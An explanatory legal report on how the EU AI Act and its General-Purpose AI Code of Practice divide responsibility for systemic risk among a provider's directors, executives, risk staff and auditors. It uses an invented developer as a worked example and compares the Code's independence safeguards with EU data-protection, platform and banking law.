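# Internal oversight of systemic risk at general-purpose AI companies under the EU AI Act

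## The law, the companies it covers and the organs of a company

The European Union adopted the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Articles 51 to 56 deal with general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has others develop it, and places it on the EU market. Every provider must produce some documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model's capabilities or reach will cause harm on a large scale.

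The Act contains almost nothing on who inside a company should handle systemic risk. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which providers may choose to sign. The Code divides the work among a company's directors, executives, risk staff and auditors, so understanding it requires a little knowledge of company law as well as AI law.

### Which models, and which duties

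The first cut is by computing power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Far fewer models belong to the systemic-risk class. *Article 51*, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains two routes into it:

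- The model has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first figure.
- The Commission designates the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must use the model's capabilities to demonstrate that it presents no systemic risk. This option matters more over time because high-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, while the threshold number of operations stays fixed until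 the Commission changes it. An ageing model could presumably end up above the threshold but well behind the most advanced models.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires all providers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The news site EUbusiness notes that providers of models with systemic risk must also notify without delay the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

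Article 55(1) then adds four duties for the systemic-risk class alone. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu gives for *Article 55*, providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
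- track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not mention a board, committee, risk officer or auditor. The closest reference is in recital 114, one of the numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties. In the European Commission's published text, *Recital 114* states that providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example through "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes".

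Any argument that the Act itself requires some internal oversight therefore has to rest on the second of the four duties, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company can hardly do this if nobody there is responsible for systemic risk. This seems to be a good reason to hold that someone must be responsible, but it doesn't help in choosing between a board committee, a risk officer and an outside council.

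The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the enforcement measures as requests for information, access to models and, as the most severe step, recalls. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. By late November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

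### What the Code is

Article 55 is short, and even a company acting in good faith could be unsure what counts as a sufficient assessment. Codes of practice under Article 56 are meant to fill that gap. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups.

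Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind it, with six vice-chairs. In a joint statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the nine describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. The chapter consists of ten commitments, and the eighth covers who does what inside the company. Its stated legal basis is Article 55(1) and recital 114, so the drafters built a fairly detailed scheme of responsibilities on the one example in the preamble. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) deals solely with how to interpret this commitment.

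Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). However, the Code itself states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). A signatory that follows every measure has a good case to put to the AI Office, but the AI Office may still reject it.

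A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one has a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers, so the authority must start by assuming that the provider complies. The Code confers no such presumption, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard appears. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the presumption for standards, as the consolidated text in *General-purpose AI models* shows.

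In its original wording, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act, giving it "general validity" throughout the Union. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage. Confirming that the Code is adequate was a lesser step.

Signing the Code mainly gives a company a simpler relationship with the regulator. For signatories, the Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, as it explains in its *General FAQ*. It has also promised some patience with those that could not implement everything immediately after signing. A signatory can leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. It can also withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will then decide whether to sign the new version.

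A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55(1) and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. A company that rejects the Code may well still be judged against it. The company can argue that a different arrangement works as well, which is useful where the Code is vague or fits the company badly, but it has to make that argument from scratch.

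### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code. Four are large American technology companies: Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Six are known mainly for their models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other eleven are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI, which is not counted among the 21, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must therefore prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

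The Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, so the 22 companies listed should not all be assumed to have systemic-risk models. Other providers may sign the chapter voluntarily, naming the models to which they will apply it. Apart from the note on xAI, the list does not show which chapters each company signed. A small firm's name on it is therefore weak evidence that the firm has taken on the systemic-risk commitments, and even weaker evidence that it has appointed anyone to carry them out.

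The list of signatories has changed. Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. Accexible, which came first on an earlier version of the European Commission's list, no longer appears on it, and the list includes no public explanation.

The Commission lists the companies that have signed the code of practice, but not those that refused. The best-known refusal is Meta's, which the company announced before the first signatures became public. Three large Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and none of the four companies was on the Commission's list in September. The missing signatures do not show that the Chinese companies refused, but this makes no legal difference, because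 any of the four that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market has to meet Article 55(1).

### The two documents

Signatories of the chapter produce two main documents, and much of what outsiders can learn about a company's internal oversight comes from them. The first is the Safety and Security Framework, which covers the whole company. It describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk: when it will run evaluations, what levels of risk it distinguishes, which level it accepts, what safeguards it will need at each, and when it expects its models to reach a level that none has reached before. It must also describe who is responsible for what. A signatory has to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and reassess the document at least once a year. Samwald and colleagues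 define "confirmed" as having received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require, so the company decides whether its board, its chief executive or some committee must approve the Framework.

The Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model or several closely related ones. The signatory uses it to explain to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. The signatory also includes its evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, and the signatory must generally update it every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office sees the whole report,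 except for redactions that national security laws require, while the public may get a summary.

### One board or two

The Code assigns responsibilities to a "management body", which it divides into a supervisory function and an executive function. The terms come from European company law, which uses them so that a single rule can apply in countries that organise the top of a company in different ways.

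A company needs people to manage it and people to monitor those managers on behalf of its owners and sometimes its workers. In a two-tier system, separate boards do these jobs. At Siemens, the German industrial group, the managing board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints the managing board's members, monitors them and can dismiss them for good cause. German law generally bars anyone from sitting on both boards at once.

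In a one-tier system, a single board is responsible for both managing and supervising the company. Microsoft has such a board, as is usual in the United States. The chief executive sits on it with outside directors, who have no other job in the company. The board leaves daily business to the chief executive and other senior executives, and the outside directors do most of the supervising. They share responsibility for the board's decisions with the chief executive they supervise.

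Samwald and colleagues cover both systems in their glossary. The executive function is setting strategy and managing the company day to day, and the supervisory function is overseeing and monitoring executive decisions. Depending on national law, different people within one body or distinct parts of that body may perform the two functions. At Siemens, the supervisory board has the supervisory function and the managing board has the executive one. At Microsoft, the outside directors have the supervisory function.

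The executive side is harder to identify in an American company, but the more sensible reading is that it includes senior executives who are not on the board. The glossary defines the management body as an organ whose members take office under national law. In the United States that organ is the board, and the chief executive is often the only executive on it, so a literal reading would limit the executive function to one or two people. But the Code's examples of members who might hold responsibilities in the executive function include a head of research, a head of product and a chief risk officer, who in most American companies are not on the board. These examples make sense only on the broader reading, which also fits better with the chapter's rule of interpretation, under which its measures serve to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

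The Code also allows oversight to rest with "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)" instead of the directors. The glossary does not define that phrase.

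## The four responsibilities the Code asks a company to assign

The eighth commitment of the Safety and Security chapter has three measures. Measure 8.1 deals with who is responsible for systemic risk, Measure 8.2 with the resources these people get, and Measure 8.3 with the company's risk culture. In Measure 8.1, Samwald and colleagues list four responsibilities:

- Oversight is supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk.
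- Ownership is managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring is helping the people who manage the risks and checking their work.
- Assurance is giving the directors, or another independent body, evidence on whether the processes are adequate.

A signatory must define these responsibilities clearly and divide them among its directors, executives, operational teams and auditors in a way that suits its structure and complexity. It can add to the list but can't remove anything, because under the glossary whatever follows "including" (or a variant of it) is a minimum.

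After this general rule, Measure 8.1 describes one arrangement in more detail, and a signatory that adopts it is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Nearly all of the Code's guidance on who should hold which post is in this optional part.

### Who holds each responsibility

To earn the presumption, a company assigns oversight to a specific committee of its supervising directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more "suitable independent bodies". Occasional discussion of AI risk at full board meetings would not qualify. The committee supervises processes, which is a narrower job than deciding on risks. It could review how the company makes release decisions without ever voting on a release. The measure does not specify how often the committee should meet or what it can stop. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that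 oversight needs directors because senior managers left to themselves can focus too much on short-term performance.

Smaller companies can follow a lighter version of the arrangement, under which they may give oversight primarily to a single director. This version is open to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, and to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both must also stay below limits on turnover or assets.

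Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that may create systemic risk, such as a head of research or a head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers of particular research areas or products, so that the people whose work creates a risk have to manage it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed much the same structure for AI companies three years before the Code. It advised against splitting ultimate responsibility between several executives because this can dilute it, but the Code allows a split. The Code has no lighter version of ownership, presumably because even a very small developer has somebody in charge of research.

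The company assigns support and monitoring to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. The job includes conducting risk assessments, so it overlaps with ownership, which covers the processes for assessing risk. To divide the work, the risk officer's staff could test the model and estimate the risk, and the owners could change the model or its safeguards in response.

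A smaller company must give at least one executive the task of support and monitoring. That executive can probably also run research or products, because the lighter version of the requirement does not repeat the ban on doing so. If the ban still applied, the lighter version would be no lighter than the ordinary one.

The Code asks companies to assign assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit or to "a relevant sub-committee", supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, as appropriate, by external assurance. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise, so Schuett argues that they need an independent ally inside the company. An external auditor would check, for example, whether the company ran its own tests when its Framework required them. This differs from external model testing, which the Code covers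 elsewhere and in which a tester might try to make a model help with a cyberattack.

In the lighter version, the directors themselves periodically assess the company's processes, for instance by approving the yearly assessment of the Framework. This assessment covers whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The weakness is that executives will often have written the assessment that the directors approve.

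### What the presumption is worth

The presumption applies only to Measure 8.1. A company that meets all four conditions could still breach Article 55, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that meets only three loses the presumption. This does not put it in breach of the measure, but it has to explain why its own arrangement suits it.

A signatory must also meet the conditions "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. This leaves less to the company's discretion than the phrase might in ordinary English. Best practice is what the providers of such models accept as working best. If most leading developers came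 to accept outside audits of their risk processes as best practice, a competitor without them would find it harder to argue that its own processes were appropriate.

The definition also gives the AI Office grounds to challenge arrangements that exist only on paper. If a company filled all four posts but gave its risk officer only two assistants to help assess a dozen models, the AI Office could reasonably conclude that the arrangement is not appropriate to the risks and that the presumption does not apply.

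"If available" is looser, and the glossary does not define it. In the list of levels across which a company divides the responsibilities, the phrase qualifies both internal and external assurance providers. This most naturally means that a company without an internal audit department need not create one to satisfy the general rule. However, the responsibility itself is to provide "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance", and nothing qualifies "internal", so somebody in the company has to do this work even without a dedicated department. For external providers, "if available" seems a weak excuse for having none, since a company can usually hire one, although auditors who understand advanced AI may be scarce.

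### Resources and approvals

Under Measure 8.2, the management body must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. The resources must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, in amounts appropriate to the systemic risks. Computing power is included because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of it, and the testers compete for it with researchers training the next model. The measure sets no minimum amounts or percentages, so an outsider would have to judge a budget by whether the work got done, for example whether the risk officer's team had to skip or shorten tests before a release.

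None of the four responsibilities includes a power to approve anything. The Code's definition of "confirmed" leaves the approval of both Frameworks and Model Reports to the company's own governance procedures. A company's procedure could let the head of research alone approve a Model Report without obviously violating Measure 8.1, since the directors' committee would still be supervising the process. The main safeguard is disclosure to the regulator. The Framework must describe how the company will determine that an updated version is confirmed, so the AI Office can see a weak procedure and check whether the company follows it.

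### The three lines model

The four responsibilities closely resemble the three lines model, which many banks and other large companies use to organise risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the best-known version and revised it in 2020. In Schuett's account, the first line is the managers who provide products and services and manage the associated risks. The second line gives them expert help but monitors and challenges them too. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the governing body, usually the board. The board is above the three lines, and external auditors are outside them.

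The model's origins are obscure. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, suggested something similar in 1999, and the name was in print by 2003. Regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and it became much more popular. In a 2015 survey cited by Schuett, 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%. These numbers probably overstate adoption, because a company with no internal audit has nobody to answer such a survey. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the model.

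Ownership in the Code corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, assurance to the third, and oversight to the role of the board. There are some differences:

- The Code allows an independent body to oversee systemic risk in place of the directors.
- In the three lines model, the third line simply is internal audit. The Code accepts an equivalent, and it treats internal and external assurance as parts of one responsibility.
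- Internal audit in the model answers to the board. Under the Code, the directors or another independent body must receive the assurance, but the head of audit could have an executive as a boss.

The model is popular, but how well it works is much less clear. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, but this does not show that they prevent harm to the public. There is somewhat more evidence on internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and perceived risk may differ from actual risk.

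The model did not prevent past corporate scandals, though the companies involved may have implemented it badly. Critics also worry that it creates a false sense of security, since each line can assume that another has dealt with a problem. Schuett still thinks the model would help AI companies find risks that nobody is managing, but he concedes that his case rests on plausibility. The case for this part of the Code also rests on plausibility.

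### An invented developer with 1,500 staff

Larkfield, an imaginary company in Dublin, trains models with systemic risk. It has 1,500 staff, which is too many for the lighter version, and a single board made up of the chief executive and six outside directors. It could assign the responsibilities as follows.

| Responsibility | Holder | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Risk committee of three outside directors | Reviews every quarter how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk |
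| Ownership | Head of research; head of product | Choose and build safeguards, lead the response to incidents, delegate to the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer, with 70 staff | Tests models, estimates risks, challenges the owners |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit, with five auditors and an outside firm | Checks whether the processes work and reports to the risk committee |

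Larkfield's large group of safety researchers is harder to place. Most of them train models to refuse dangerous requests. Because they build safeguards, they stay with the head of research as part of ownership. The people who test whether the safeguards work move to the chief risk officer. Schuett advises caution because technical safety teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. Larkfield would have to make the new job explicit as well as redraw the organisation chart.

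Larkfield's head of security protects the models against theft but does not own the risk of theft. Under the Code, risk owners are executives whose own business activities may create risk, and the head of security has no such activities. Larkfield therefore makes the head of research the owner of this risk.

The table does not include the chief executive because Measure 8.1 assigns her no responsibilities by title. However, the owners and the risk officer all report to her, and she approves every Model Report under Larkfield's own procedures.

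Suppose a new model is much better at finding software flaws than anyone expected. The chief risk officer's staff discover this in their tests and conclude that the model has reached a higher risk tier. The head of research adds safeguards, the staff test again, and the chief executive approves the Model Report after reading the risk officer's written opinion. Months later, internal audit finds that the second round of tests began before the safeguards were complete, and informs the risk committee.

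If criminals then use the model in a serious cybersecurity breach, the head of product leads the response, and Larkfield must normally send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code makes incident response part of ownership, which is a little odd here because it gives the job to the executive with the most to lose commercially. Larkfield could reduce the problem by having the chief risk officer review the report before it is sent.

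Larkfield has to describe the whole allocation in its Framework. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a public-domain template Framework with a part on risk responsibility that a company could adapt.

### Three hard cases

Suppose Larkfield abolishes the post of chief risk officer and puts its head of research in charge of safety as well. This is fine if "safety" means only building safeguards, which was already part of ownership. If it also includes monitoring, Larkfield loses the presumption. It could still argue that the arrangement suits its structure, but that would be hard because a company of 1,500 people can afford another executive.

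Combining the roles would bring technical expertise to risk oversight. Schuett reports, as a weakness of the three lines model, that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and few people understand a new AI model better than those who trained it. But Larkfield could get most of this benefit by having researchers advise a separate risk officer. Campos and colleagues want the adviser and the decision-maker to be different people because decisions otherwise tend to give way to deadlines and performance targets, and a head of research has many of both.

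A less obvious case is a head of safety who runs no research but reports to the head of research. The wording allows this, since it only bars her from being responsible for research herself. However, she must also be a member of the management body in its executive function, and it is doubtful that someone two levels below the chief executive would be. Even if she formally qualifies, her boss can overrule her, which raises the broader question of what makes an overseer independent.

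The second case is a chief executive who chairs the risk committee. The German ban on sitting on both boards largely prevents this, but it could happen at Larkfield. Measure 8.1 does not explicitly exclude the chief executive, but the committee must belong to the management body "in its supervisory function", and a chief executive who chaired it would be supervising her own decisions. Larkfield would probably lose the presumption, and calling the committee an independent body would not change that. She could attend meetings and answer questions without causing this problem.

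Many companies also have a committee of executives that makes decisions about risk, and it too may be called the risk committee. The chief executive is a natural choice to chair it. Campos and colleagues recommend such a committee, but they treat it as part of management's decision-making and assign oversight to the board. Whether a "risk committee" in a company's Framework counts as oversight therefore depends on who sits on it.

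Last, suppose that Larkfield has no internal audit function. Medium-sized AI labs usually had none when Schuett wrote in 2022, and he suggested that they create a small team or give the task to at least one person. Larkfield might instead hire an accounting firm, which could well count as "equivalent" to an internal audit function if it works throughout the year, has access to everything and reports to the directors. A single external review each year would be a weaker substitute, since outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and the review covers only one point in time.

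Without any equivalent, Larkfield can't claim the presumption and must rely on the words "if available". Those words might protect a company that has only just outgrown the lighter version and is still recruiting, but they are a much weaker defence for one that has decided it doesn't want auditors, because it must still give its directors internal assurance.

### How the text changed between drafts

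The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was much more explicit. It named the three lines model and proposed indicators of whether a company had allocated responsibility properly. Except under the lighter regime for small companies, a signatory would have appointed a chief risk officer or equivalent, and an internal audit function would have reported directly to the directors responsible for oversight. Those directors would have had access to at least all the information the company documented for the authorities.

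The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published on 11 March 2025, removed the indicators. Its Commitment II.10 already has the three parts of the final Commitment 8: clear responsibilities, appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture. It also requires signatories to allocate responsibility in proportion to their complexity, their governance structure and the systemic risks. The final text keeps this idea in the phrases "as suitable" and "as appropriate".

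The third draft and the final text differ more in the neighbouring commitments. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from sixteen to ten. A separate commitment to assess the adequacy of the Framework became part of the first commitment. The commitment not to retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities became one of several examples of a healthy risk culture in Measure 8.3. The third draft also had a commitment to obtain independent external assessments before a model's release, unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final text covers outside evaluators under model evaluation, and a signatory that uses none must justify this in its Model Report.

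The final Code guarantees directors less than the second draft did. The second draft required the company to report its assessments of the Framework to the supervising directors. The final provision on these assessments does not mention directors. They appear only in the lighter version of assurance, which gives approving the assessment as an example of what they might do. The final text also drops the guaranteed minimum of information, leaving only "access to information and knowledge" in Measure 8.2. A company can still give its directors all the information, and a good one will, but the final text makes it easier to give them less.

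### The dispute over the legal basis

A group of model providers had lobbied for a looser text in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which called the commitment on responsibility "overly prescriptive and cumbersome". They argued that companies should decide for themselves how to allocate responsibilities, and that the Code should not impose reporting lines or corporate audit functions. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to the federal ministry for digital affairs in February 2025, according to two entries in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

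Industry groups also objected on legal grounds, arguing that parts of the drafts went beyond the Act. Euronews (2025) quoted Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe making this complaint about the external risk assessments in the third draft. An unsigned industry paper on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement*, objected to treating the Act's recitals as enforceable obligations. That objection was about the copyright rules, but it applies at least as well to Commitment 8, which rests largely on recital 114.

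The recital's example of accountability and governance processes partly answers the legal objection, because it gave the drafters good grounds for treating a company's organisation as a way of reducing risk. But a recital can't create a duty, and this one is far too general to show that the Act requires a chief risk officer or an internal audit department. The objection would be strong if the Code were binding on every provider.

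The better reply is that the Code isn't binding. A provider can decline to sign and show the AI Office that it complies by other means. A signatory can ignore the presumption and rely on the general rule. The final text requires no particular job title and accepts an equivalent to internal audit, so the developers got much of what they asked for. The German industry association Bitkom acknowledged in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the final Code was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act, but still expected a lot of bureaucracy.

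In practice, companies have less freedom than this suggests. The AI Office may still judge a non-signatory against the Code, and a signatory without the presumption has to explain its compliance in more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. That is a reason to welcome the chapter, but it is also what the developers were complaining about.

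The burden also depends on how many companies the rules cover. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years. Four separate responsibilities are a modest demand on Google or Microsoft, but a separate risk executive and an audit function are a real expense for a company just above the limits for the lighter version. The objection that the Code is too prescriptive is stronger for such a company than for the companies that raised it.

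## What independence means and what secures it

The chief risk officer of Larkfield, the imaginary developer in Dublin, has no research or product duties. The Code sets no other condition for her independence. But the chief executive sets her salary, approves her budget and can dismiss her. When her staff find a problem a week before a launch, those powers probably matter more than her job description.

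An overseer's position makes her independent of the people she assesses to the extent that they can't reward or punish her for her conclusions, they can't control what she examines or whom she tells, and she has no personal stake in what she finds. Independence comes in degrees and is always from particular people. Larkfield's internal auditors, for example, could be quite independent of the head of research but hardly independent of the chief executive.

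The Code's glossary (Samwald et al.) defines independence only for outsiders. An "independent external" party has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and is free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. Employees depend financially on the signatory, so this definition can't be the standard for a risk officer.

### Objectivity, authority and expertise

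Objectivity is unbiased judgement, which people can exercise without being independent. A researcher with a large launch bonus, for example, may still candidly report a failed test. A risk officer with complete job security is independent, but is not objective if they decided years ago that AI risk is hype. Regulators have a good practical reason to concentrate on independence, because they can read contracts and organisation charts but can't inspect a state of mind.

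Independence differs from authority, which is the power to change what happens, for instance by delaying a release, and from expertise, which is the ability to recognise a problem. An overseer can be independent and lack both, in which case nobody interferes with her because she cannot influence the company's decisions.

Authority over business decisions can also undermine a risk officer's independence. EBA (2022), an answer from the European Banking Authority, concerns chief risk officers who chair the committee that grants loans. The worry was that such an officer becomes responsible for business decisions and has no route for escalating them to the chief executive. The answer cites bank law, which requires the risk function to be independent of operational functions but also actively involved in all material decisions on risk management. These requirements are in some tension when the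 officer chairs the loan committee.

At an AI developer, giving an officer the power to block releases seems safer than giving her the duty to approve them. If she can only block releases, she is never responsible for getting a product out, whereas chairing the committee that approves them will sooner or later require her to assess the results of her own decisions.

### The parts of independence, and what the Code does about them

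An outsider can't check "independence" as such, but can check seven parts of it:

- The reporting line determines who hears the overseer's findings and whether anyone can edit them first. Board minutes and copies of her reports would show this.
- Appointment and removal determine whose favour she needs to get the job and keep it.
- Pay and equity determine whether she loses money when a launch slips. Her contract shows most of this.
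- A budget that the assessed executives can cut is a way of punishing her without touching her salary.
- Access to information determines whether she sees raw test results or only a summary from the people who ran the tests.
- Freedom from instructions means that nobody can tell her which risks to examine or what to conclude.
- Conflicting duties make her the judge of her own work.

The Code's rule on resources, Measure 8.2, deals firmly with two of the seven, budget and information. But the "management bodies" that oversee the allocation of resources include the executives, so a chief executive who cuts the risk officer's budget may also be the person overseeing that cut.

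Two more parts are only partly covered. The bar on combining monitoring with research or product duties is only a condition of the presumption, so a company that gives up the presumption can combine them. Assurance must reach the supervising directors or another independent body, but the risk officer's findings need not, so Larkfield's officer could report only to the chief executive.

The Code contains no specific requirement on appointment and removal, pay, or freedom from instructions. The closest provision is Measure 8.3, on risk culture, which gives examples of a healthy culture. One is setting incentives and giving risk staff "sufficient independence" to encourage unbiased assessment. Another, on retaliation, covers only people who inform the authorities, so it would not help an officer who loses her job for informing the board.

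The AI Office might still require these parts indirectly. The examples in Measure 8.3 are optional, but under the sentence before them, signatories must take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. A company would struggle to defend a launch bonus for its chief risk officer under that sentence. It could reply that it secures a balanced approach in other ways, and the Code doesn't say which ways are enough, so the outcome of such a dispute is hard to predict.

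### Three posts that EU law already protects

EU legislators have written more detailed protections for overseers in other fields, including banking and data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public authorities, and organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer who advises on compliance and monitors it.

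Article 38 of the GDPR sets out the data protection officer's position. Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer*, a lawyer's guide, lists the safeguards, including early involvement, resources, freedom from instructions, a direct reporting line and a ban on dismissing or penalising the officer for doing the job. The officer may have other duties if they create no conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an officer who also chaired his employer's works council. It held that a conflict may exist if the other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. By analogy, someone who decides how Larkfield trains its models should not also check them.

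The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Under Article 41, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the head of this function is an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks. The company can't remove the head without that body's prior approval. The management body must also define the arrangements that ensure the head's independence and is accountable for them, so directors can't treat interference with the head's work as a matter for executives alone.

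Article 76 of Directive 2013/36/EU, which covers how banks organise risk management, is stricter still. Its older wording, in *Prudential Supervision*, already barred banks from removing the head of risk without the supervising directors' approval. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) amended the article, and member states had to apply most of the changes from January 2026. The final text from the Council of the EU extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, and requires all three functions to be independent of the bank's executives and able to report directly to the supervising directors. Article 92 of Directive 2013/36/EU requires that the pay of control staff not depend on the performance of the businesses they control.

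| Part | The Code | Data protection officer | Platform's head of compliance | Bank's head of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Only for assurance, to the supervising directors or another independent body | Direct to the highest level of management | Direct to the management body | Direct to the supervising directors |
| Appointment and removal | No rule | No dismissal for doing the job | Removal needs the management body's approval | Removal needs the supervising directors' approval |
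| Pay and equity | Incentives appear only as an example of good risk culture | No penalty for doing the job, but no rule on bonuses | No specific rule | Pay must not depend on the results of the businesses she controls |
| Budget | Appropriate staff, money and computing power | Necessary resources, including for training | Sufficient resources | Sufficient resources |
| Information | Access to information and knowledge | Access to data and processing operations; early involvement | No express right | A part in all material decisions on risk management |
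| Freedom from instructions | No rule | Explicit | Only through independence from operations | Only through independence from executives |
| Conflicting duties | No research or product duties, as a condition of the presumption | Other duties only if they create no conflict | Distinct responsibility; the management body must prevent conflicts | Distinct responsibility, with an exception for simpler banks |

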